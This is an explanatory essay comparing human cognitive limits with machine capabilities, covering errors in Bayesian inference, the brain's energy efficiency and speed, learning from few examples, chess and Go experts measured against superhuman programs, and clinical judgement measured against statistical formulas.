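People can make errors when they take in evidence, combine it or respond. Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) separated these sources of error by showing people series of striped patches, whose tilts were clues to the right answer, and varying the number of patches and possible answers. Errors in combining the clues would build up with each new patch, while errors in responding would enter only once, at the end. According to *Noise in Cognition* (2025), they found that imprecision in combining the clues could explain almost all of the gap between people and the ideal observer.

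A person can follow the right method and still fall short, as when someone who knows how to add makes a mistake in a long column of figures. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately for a wrong method and for imprecise use of a right one. Teaching can replace a bad method, but it may do little for imprecision in the brain's own operations.

People also seem to overlook this imprecision. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a set of striped patches. They allowed for the uncertainty of a faint image, but not for the errors they added themselves when averaging patches that differed. People may also allow too little for faint images. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making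 in autism* (2025) reports that both autistic and non-autistic people strayed further from the ideal rule as the contrast fell.

People can also fall short of the optimum by thinking for too long. Lieder and Griffiths note that in timed tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people collect more evidence before answering than would maximize their earnings.

### Can costs excuse anything?

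If a student gives up on a problem after two seconds, a theorist who can freely choose the penalty for thinking can set it high enough to make giving up the best policy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made this objection to Lieder and Griffiths. They argued that a brain's architecture constrains everything it does, so in the extreme case calling the result optimal means nothing. Christopher Bates and colleagues criticized researchers for assuming a different limit for each topic, such as time for decisions and storage for memory, and proposed a single measure of information capacity for all of them.

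A recent model illustrates the problem. People who predict a series of random events often let the last few outcomes sway them too much. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) explains this by putting a price $c$ on holding precise beliefs, which changes Bayes' rule to

$$\text{new belief} \propto (\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood})^{1/(1+c)}$$

With $c = 0$ this is the ordinary rule. With $c = 0.25$ the exponent is 0.8, and because it is applied again with each new observation, evidence that is ten observations old counts for only about a tenth as much as the newest. The model reproduces the pattern well. But someone who believed that the odds kept changing would discount old evidence in much the same way even if precision carried no penalty ($c = 0$), so a good fit cannot establish that the penalty is real.

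Lieder and Griffiths reply that the time and mental resources that thinking uses are facts about the brain, which researchers can measure separately. They can time an elementary mental operation or test how much a person can hold in working memory, then use the result to predict behaviour in a new task. Where no such measurement exists, researchers should test whether the model predicts something it was not built to explain.

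One of their examples passes that test. A computer searched for the best strategy in a game of choosing between bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much likelier than the rest, it found a strategy that researchers had not described before, which is to look only at the payoffs for the likeliest outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy when it is best.

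The reply is right in principle, but researchers have seldom followed it fully. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that they often have to estimate the costs from the behaviour they are explaining, and Rahnev observes that very few papers fix everything in advance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's predictions left little room for adjustment, but they included no cost of thinking, so they test people's accuracy and not their use of time.

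Davis and Marcus also gave examples that are hard to explain as the best use of limited resources. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Memory tricks, such as picturing items along an imagined route, let ordinary people remember far more with the same brain. Lieder and Griffiths answered that human memory may suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding the way home, better than those people face today. That may well be true, but it means memory falls short in the world where people now live and where machines will compete with them. Lieder and Griffiths also say that they assume optimality to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, and never meant to prove people rational.

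### The same choice with cheaper thought

Suppose a machine makes the driver's series of choices instead and can imagine a case in a thousandth of a second, with everything else unchanged. It can consider 101 cases in about a tenth of a second, and it will be right almost exactly 70% of the time. When errors carry no penalty, it earns about $250 an hour, nearly a third more than the $190 earned by a person who thinks for exactly the right length of time. Better habits could not close this gap, because she has made no mistake that they could correct.

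Explaining human errors by the time and energy that thinking takes can therefore strengthen the case that machines could do better, because a machine that needs less of either has less reason to make those errors. How much less it needs depends on the speed and energy use of brains and computers. But faster or more efficient thinking will not get the machine above 70% without better data, such as images from a traffic camera on the bridge.

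A fast machine doesn't automatically make good use of its speed, either. If its designers had it simulate 100,000 cases before every choice, it would take 100 seconds to choose and ten to act. It would still be right 70% of the time, but it would earn about $23 an hour, far less than the person it replaced.

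## Measurements of the brain's energy use, speed and learning

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. If the laws of physics ruled out much more efficient hardware, a machine could use far less energy than a person to think only if it used a better method. Two writers on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, have published estimates of the brain's efficiency that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

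### Landauer's limit

The minimum heat that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit is

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has only one possible state. Physical laws conserve information, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings, which takes heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin) the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would be enough for

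$$\frac{20}{2.97 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ erasures a second}$$

The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another. If each synapse is active once a second and each activation counts as one bit operation, the limit allows almost 70 million times as many operations as the brain performs.

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's energy efficiency is "something like half a million times" below the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to the thousands of ions that each stretch of nerve fibre must pump in and out before it can fire again. His estimate and Cannell's may differ because they assume different firing rates. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed that synapses fire about 100 times a second, which would make the ratio 670,000. Cannell thinks the average is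 nearer once every two seconds.

The answer depends even more on how much work a synapse does per event. If each event is equivalent to 10,000 bit operations, four of the eight orders of magnitude disappear. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that Landauer's principle gives a reasonable but loose upper limit on the brain's computation, and that the brain almost certainly computes many orders of magnitude less. David Wolpert was more cautious in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). He said the brain uses so much energy that we should presume it is highly optimized, but that scientists know too little about how it computes even to state the problem precisely.

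### Reliable bits and long wires

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that Landauer's figure is far too low for any practical computer, partly because bits are unreliable at that energy. At Landauer's minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts, a bit comes out wrong nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about once in 100 times, and errors become very rare only at about 1 electronvolt, 50 times the minimum.

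He also counted the cost of moving signals. Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each of which uses up a bit's worth of energy as the signal passes. His figures imply about a billion metres of fibre in the brain, carrying an average of 10 bits a second:

$$10 \text{ bits/s} \times 10^{18} \text{ nm} \times 10^{-19} \text{ J per bit per nm} = 1 \text{ watt}$$

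He estimates that the synapses need up to another watt, based on comparing each one to an analogue multiplier that uses about 100,000 charged particles to get a precise result. He puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, so the brain would be within about one order of magnitude of the limit.

The energy use of nerve fibres shows why the two estimates differ. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for every millimetre it travels, which is 1.7 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But if that minimum applies separately to each of the million nanometres in a millimetre, the nerve uses only 1.7 times the minimum energy required.

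Thermodynamics does not require this repeated use of energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Ordinary copper network cable also uses less energy than Cannell estimates. It can carry 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres while the equipment at both ends uses perhaps 4 to 10 watts in total. That is at most 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, half of Cannell's lowest estimate for electronic wires. His figure is therefore not a law of nature, although the wires inside chips and brains are much thinner and lose more energy than network cable.

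DaemonicSigil also objected that, although a reliable bit takes more energy to represent, a device can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil's other objection was that multiplication doesn't require analogue parts. The thermodynamic minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 electronvolts for Cannell's analogue version.

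Cannell answered that brains and ordinary chips do lose all the energy in each bit. Avoiding that loss would take reversible computers, which hardly anyone is trying to build and which may never be practical. But he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". Both writers can then be right, because the brain may be fairly close to the best that ordinary electronics can do and still be millions of times less efficient than physics allows. Only the physical limit determines what a machine could ever achieve, and it leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

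### Using more energy

Machines can make up for inefficiency by using more energy, just as airliners burn tonnes of fuel to cross the Atlantic faster than birds, which fly a long way on very little food. Cannell estimated that with the right software, chips available in 2022 could run a brain-sized model on a kilowatt or less. A kilowatt is about 100 times his estimate of the brain's power use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, using a kilowatt continuously costs less than $900 a year, a small expense for a machine that could do a skilled person's job.

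The body also limits how much power a brain could use. *Energetics of the brain and AI* points out that the brain is cooled by 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood a minute, which is only just enough because the blood arrives at body temperature. A data centre can cool its processors with chilled water and spread them over several buildings.

Energy affects how many machines people could run more than how capable each could be. A billion of Cannell's one-kilowatt models would draw a terawatt, about a quarter of the world's average electricity output. Energy also affects how quickly machines could improve. Cannell was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more capable within days. An AI improving that fast would have to use existing chips, because it could not wait for someone to invent reversible ones.

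### Speed

Nerve cells fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips go through about a billion cycles a second, and signals in their wires travel at about half the speed of light. Electronics is about a million times faster in both respects.

Yudkowsky thinks that computers can use methods that brains cannot, because they can carry out far more steps in sequence. He cites neuroscientists' "hundred-step rule": if a nerve cell fires about 100 times a second, anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in sequence, however many cells work side by side. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be only about 10¹² remarks long.

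Long exact calculations benefit from this, which is why a pocket calculator is better at multiplication than any person. But much of thinking may not need such long sequences. Cannell notes that people recognize complicated scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, which is a dozen to a hundred steps, so the brain's sequences are short, at least for vision. The neural networks behind modern AI also do most of their computation in parallel.

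He also explains why a million-fold faster chip does not give a million-fold faster mind. By his estimate, a single graphics chip of 2021 could do the calculations for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had so little memory that storing the network would take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run 1,000 copies of the network at the brain's speed, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because they would spend too much time moving data. The copies could still do a lot of work if it divided easily, and chips with faster memory would reduce the delay.

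### Ten bits a second

People take in information much faster than they act on it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people's behaviour usually carries around 10 bits of information a second. They measured how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

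Typing shows how the measure works. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Written English carries about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Cannell estimates that the senses take in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, even after compression, which is several hundred thousand bits a second.

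The figure of 10 bits a second is low partly because the measure ignores most of what a body does. Blinking or hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the typed text, so neither counts, and nor does controlling the dozens of muscles a person uses to type while sitting upright. The figure therefore doesn't show that the brain as a whole processes only 10 bits a second.

The rate in bits per second is more useful as a measure of what people can get done. Zheng and Meister remarked, half in jest, that someone typing through a brain implant with a huge number of electrodes might eventually communicate about as fast as someone on the telephone. If they are right, better connections to the brain will not speed people up much. Machines do not have this limit. A language model that writes 75 words a second produces about 400 bits a second by the same measure, though this does not account for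 the quality of the writing.

### Learning from few examples

People often learn from limited data better than any other known system. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million after ten years, enough to speak fluently. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly 100 billion words, more than 1,000 times as many. He thought models of its kind would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance.

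His own figure for people is much higher than the one above, at about 10 billion words for an older adult, but it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. At 20,000 words a day, the total over 64 years would be less than 500 million.

Word counts exaggerate the difference, however, because a child does not learn from words alone. A child who hears the word "cup" can usually see one and pick it up, while GPT-3 had only text. The child also begins with a brain that evolution has shaped, while GPT-3 began with random numbers.

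Machines come closer in vision. The ImageNet test gives a program five guesses at what a photograph shows. Cannell reports that people succeed about 75% of the time without training and up to 95% with it. By 2021 the best programs had reached 99% after learning from a million labelled pictures, and one matched trained people with a tenth of the labels, or about 100 for each category. People have seen far more than a million images by adulthood, so it is not obvious whether people or programs learned from less.

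Cannell also claims that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became as good as a human champion at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. He seems to have made an arithmetic mistake, because he counts 4 million training positions, but the numbers he gives (100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each) multiply to 400 million. At 100 positions a game, AlphaZero needed about 4 million games, 100 times a professional's ten-year total.

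People still seem to learn far more from each game or sentence than current programs do. This need not hold machines back where examples are plentiful, since a program can play millions of games overnight. It matters more for rare diseases or new kinds of experiment, where nobody can supply millions of cases. Human learning also shows that a physical system can learn from much less data than current programs use, and some estimates of how far AI software could improve start from this.

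### Why evolution has not done better

Natural selection has been working on brains for hundreds of millions of years, so an easy improvement ought to have appeared by now. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg therefore suggested testing proposals to enhance people by asking why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They saw three kinds of good answer, which are that conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, that evolution may favour something other than what we want, or that evolution may have been unable to produce the change.

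All three apply to intelligence. A bigger brain needs more food, which was often scarce, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky thinks difficult births are enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size, but he doubts that human heads are already as large as birth allows, since some people have larger heads than usual and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more surviving children, not more discoveries. For example, John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of the twentieth century, had one child.

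Evolution is slow as well. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction $s$ more surviving offspring, in a population of $N$ people, then

$$\text{chance that it spreads to everyone} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

A mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes about 875 generations to do so, or nearly 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. Some designs can't evolve at all because the half-finished versions would be useless, which is probably why animals have legs and not wheels. Engineers can plan a whole wheel before they make one, and the computers they build aren't subject to the size limit that the birth canal puts on human brains.

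The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses around 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that extra thinking must have kept benefiting our ancestors as their brains grew, because otherwise better-organized brains would have shrunk and done the same work for less food. But we can't infer from this how much a brain four times larger than ours would help, because our brains also differ from a chimpanzee's in organization. Size alone clearly doesn't determine intelligence, since the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion nerve cells in its cortex, by a count Cannell cites, against about 20 billion in ours.

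Cannell gives most of the credit for human success to language, which lets each generation learn from the last. He thinks a species can make that step only once, so machines will not leave people behind as people left chimpanzees behind. Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely crossed that threshold. They pass on knowledge by slow speech and years of schooling, and much of an expert's skill dies with the expert. Machines need only minutes to copy everything they have learned. So even if Cannell is right about how people pulled ahead, machines may still gain further advantages from sharing knowledge.

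### Differences between people

Von Neumann's brain was not noticeably larger than other people's, and presumably used about as much energy. Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in scientific ability do not require large gains in computing power. If so, most brains perform well below what their size and energy supply allow. This does not by itself show that anything could outperform von Neumann.

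Cannell suspects that the best minds are already close to the limit of what a brain can do. He argues that about 100 billion people have lived, and none of them seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann. He adds that scientific fame exaggerates differences in ability, because whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit. But most of those 100 billion people never had the chance to learn any mathematics, so the number who could have shown such ability is much smaller.

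Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, and Cannell has suggested that these hold most people below the brain's potential. The cleverest people would then be those with unusually few, and there might be little room above them. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* recalled genetic studies finding that harmful mutations have some effect, but that most of the inherited variation comes from many common gene variants that each make a small difference, as with height. That might leave more room above the cleverest people, though a forum comment is weak evidence for a claim about genetics.

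Suppose that 1,000 such variants affect intelligence equally and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. People would have 500 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The luckiest of eight billion people would have about 600, and would still lack about 400 possible improvements.

If the effects added up, someone with all 1,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations above average. The same sum for height predicts a person nearly four metres tall, whose skeleton would probably fail, so the effects must stop adding up at some point. But the tallest people alive have not reached the height at which bones fail, and the most intelligent people may likewise not be at the limit of what a brain can do.

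## Chess and Go experts measured against perfect or superhuman play

Nobody knows how able the best possible brain would be, but in chess and Go we can measure how far the best players fall short of perfect or superhuman play. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. For other chess positions, and for Go, programs far stronger than any person can grade each move. The players' shortfall is hard to blame on carelessness, because professionals start as children, play for money and can study the recorded games of earlier players.

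### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and a player rated $D$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000. Players above about 2500 are among the best in the world, and usually fewer than five people are above 2800.

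Ratings compare players only with one another, so being the top-rated human does not show how close someone is to perfect play. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go. The next year a new version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the original 100–0 after three days of training, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). If the new version had been only 400 rating points stronger, it would have won all 100 games in about one of every 14,000 such matches, so the gap was almost certainly larger, and the program that beat Lee was far from the best possible play.

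### Endgames with a known answer

A chess *tablebase* lists every position with up to a certain number of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build one by working backwards from positions where the game is over. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for six pieces or fewer to find mistakes in real games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move could make the result worse.

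Their data came from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and a million tournament games between very strong players. These gave 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions. For each position they calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called the blunder potential, $\beta$. A simple formula came close to the actual error rates:

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

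Here $c$ is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. Part of the difference between the groups is due to time limits, since the analysis concentrated on amateur games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

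Anderson and colleagues then tested what best predicts a mistake. They took a set of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and had a program guess which were which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given the players' ratings alone, and 53% when given only the time left. When given the difficulty of the position, measured mainly by its blunder potential, it was right 75% of the time, and adding ratings and time made no difference. Players rated 2700 made more mistakes in positions where 90% of moves were blunders than players rated 1200 made in positions where 30% were.

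Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 can expect to score 97% against one rated 1200, because small differences on each move add up over a game. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in the same position, ratings predicted mistakes 62% of the time. In a few common positions, though, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. In all their examples, the player could have won by force, so the mistakes were not clever gambles. Perhaps the stronger players were following a rule that usually works.

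People were also worse than the program at predicting where others would blunder. In an online quiz, 720 chess players looked at pairs of positions and guessed which one a player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program, which got most of its accuracy from the blunder potential alone.

The endgame study is unusually clear evidence that even very strong players fall short, because the right answers are certain. It is weaker evidence of what a cleverer mind could do, because a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up stored answers. The seven-piece tablebase takes up more than 100 terabytes, and no computer could store all of chess this way. A machine that plays well from the opening therefore has to judge positions it cannot solve, as people do.

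### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Minkyu Shin and colleagues at the City University of Hong Kong (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the program would have chosen. The researchers compared the two estimates to calculate a "decision quality index". Scientific American reports that the index stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. According to Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go*, the yearly median stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

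Players also became more inventive. Shin's team called a move novel if no earlier recorded game had the same move after the same sequence of moves. The share of games with novel strategies rose from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

In 2015, professionals were still missing things that they could learn within two or three years, although the level line could reasonably have suggested that they were about as good as people can get. A long plateau among hard-working experts is therefore poor evidence that they have reached even the human limit.

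The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The index seems to measure play against an average human level, because people would score below zero almost every year if it measured them against the program's own play. It therefore shows that professionals improved, but not how much of the gap they closed. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale reads the same data as showing very little effect on how well people play.

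The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised another objection, that players who train with machines will naturally make more moves that machines rate highly. A player who copied a program's habits, good and bad, would score well when a similar program rated the moves. This would be a serious problem if the rating program were about as strong as the players. It is far stronger, so most of the moves it rates higher are probably better, though some of the gain may be a matter of style.

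Later work suggests that players improved by learning from the programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves from around the time a strong program became publicly available. Professionals' moves improved and matched the program's suggestions more often, especially early in the game. Players with access to such programs improved once they could see the calculations behind the moves, while players without access did not.

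Openings probably improved most because early positions recur from game to game, so a player can study a program's preferred moves beforehand and remember them. By the middle of the game, the position is usually new, and the player has to judge it without help.

### A two-stone head start

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He began each game with a head start of two stones on the board. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, estimated that this head start is worth about 18 points. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals who have the same advantage.

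The other conditions favoured Shin Jinseo too. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Morse added that the organisers had toned down settings that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a handicap. They plan to make KataGo stronger in later years, which should give a better measure of the gap.

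A handicap measures the gap differently from an Elo rating. Eighteen points is about 5% of the 361 points on the board, so the best human is not far behind in territory, but in an even game that difference is enough to lose almost every time. An engineer whose bridge is 5% heavier than necessary has still done well, so whether a shortfall is large depends partly on how much it affects the result.

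Shin Jinseo's second game also shows what people have learned from programs. He chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills a whole corner. Morse said Shin played it perfectly because he had memorized the right answers from KataGo. With the corner settled, the program had less room to catch up.

In Morse's opinion, Shin Jinseo calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games, but lacked the program's ability to tell which of two very different resulting positions was better. This is one teacher's impression, but it contradicts the usual idea that machines win by calculating more. If Morse is right, much of the gap comes from judgement that KataGo acquired in training, and some of that judgement might be teachable.

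### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some of this judgement directly. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that it developed many of the concepts human players use, so centuries of human study had found much of what matters. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people had missed.

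When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network represents it internally as a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a second list of numbers, $v$, that separated the two:

$$\text{minimize } \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ at every step } t$$

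The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a rejected one. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be more present in AlphaZero's preferred line than in the rejected one. (For concepts that the preferred line avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Minimizing the total size of $v$ keeps the concept simple.

The researchers used positions that illustrated each candidate concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts could be described at least as well in terms of positions from grandmasters' games.

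Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
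| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters raised their puzzle score from 25% to 47% after the lesson. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

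The experiment was small. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too low. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, this pattern implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but by a smaller margin.

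There was also no comparison group. Grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero positions might have improved as much, just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. Some of the learning may not have shown up in the scores. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) noted that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

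The researchers selected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the weaker version was only 75 rating points behind. These positions were hard even for a superhuman program, so the world champions' starting score of 25% does not mean that they usually choose the wrong move.

### Why machines could pull ahead

Together with the Go results, the experiment suggests that generations of motivated experts, working on a problem with fixed rules, still played far below what was possible. It also suggests that they fell short partly because they lacked knowledge that people could learn once a machine had found it. This is evidence against the view that experts fall short only because brains are slow or small. But teaching has not brought anyone up to the machines' level, and it may never do so.

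Games also suit machines unusually well, which is one reason some writers think they are a misleading guide to other tasks. The rules of Go fit on a page and never change, so a program can simulate the game exactly and determine who won. AlphaZero could therefore play millions of games against itself without its early mistakes harming anyone.

A doctor deciding whether to operate has none of these advantages. The patient may take years to recover or relapse, and nobody finds out what would have happened with the other treatment. This makes it hard for doctors to learn from experience, so their shortfall could be larger than a Go professional's. But a machine cannot close that gap by practising overnight, because nobody can write down the rules that determine whether a patient gets better.

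## Professional judgement compared with formulas and algorithms

Medicine has no exact rules like those of Go, but a statistician can use past cases to write a formula that predicts whether a patient will recover. A typical formula takes a few facts about a person, such as school grades or test scores, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes that ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the psychologists had. Gary Klein was an unlikely co-author for Kahneman because he had spent his career studying firefighters and nurses who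 decide well.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing professionals' judgements with formulas, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their largest leads were in tasks as different as predicting college grades, detecting throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. The professionals lost by more in the studies where they had information from an interview.

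When the formula and the expert are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs almost nothing to run. But its 10% lead is modest, and in just over half of the studies, replacing the expert with a formula would not have improved the predictions.

### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Lewis Goldberg (1970) found that formulas built to imitate individual clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, which may help explain why professionals do worse than formulas. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients whose diagnoses he already had from other sources. For each clinician, he worked out which weights on the test's 11 scales best reproduced that clinician's judgements, then used those weights to judge new cases.

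Robyn Dawes (1979) later set out the results as correlations with the true diagnosis, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect:

| Source of the diagnosis | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, on average | 0.28 |
| Models of the individual clinicians, on average | 0.31 |
| All the scales weighted equally | 0.34 |
| Formula fitted to the true diagnoses | 0.46 |

A model of a clinician contains no information that the clinician lacks. It does better because it gives the same answer every time for the same profile, while a person may be swayed by tiredness or by the previous case. The increase in correlation from 0.31 to 0.46 comes instead from better weights. The clinicians fell well short of what the profiles allowed, but even the best formula accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in diagnoses (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

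### Noise audits

An organisation can measure inconsistency among its staff by giving several of them the same case, which is called a *noise audit*. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent one application to two of its offices and got very different quotes. In an interview in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalled asking an insurer's executives how far apart two of their underwriters, picked at random, would price the same policy. They expected a gap of about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median gap was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the staff who decide how much to pay on claims. With a 55% gap, one underwriter might ask for $7,250 and another for $12,750.

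The executives had apparently never noticed, because each policy normally goes to one underwriter, so nobody sees what a second would have charged.

A noise audit needs no right answer, because two different prices for the same policy can't both be right. For the same reason it cannot detect *bias*, an error that all the underwriters share. In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a standard identity to show how the two add up. If $n$ people give judgements $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the right answer is $t$, then

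$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

or, in words, mean squared error = bias² + noise². Each person's error is the shared bias plus a personal deviation from the average. Squaring that sum also produces a product of the two, but the deviations average zero, so the products cancel.

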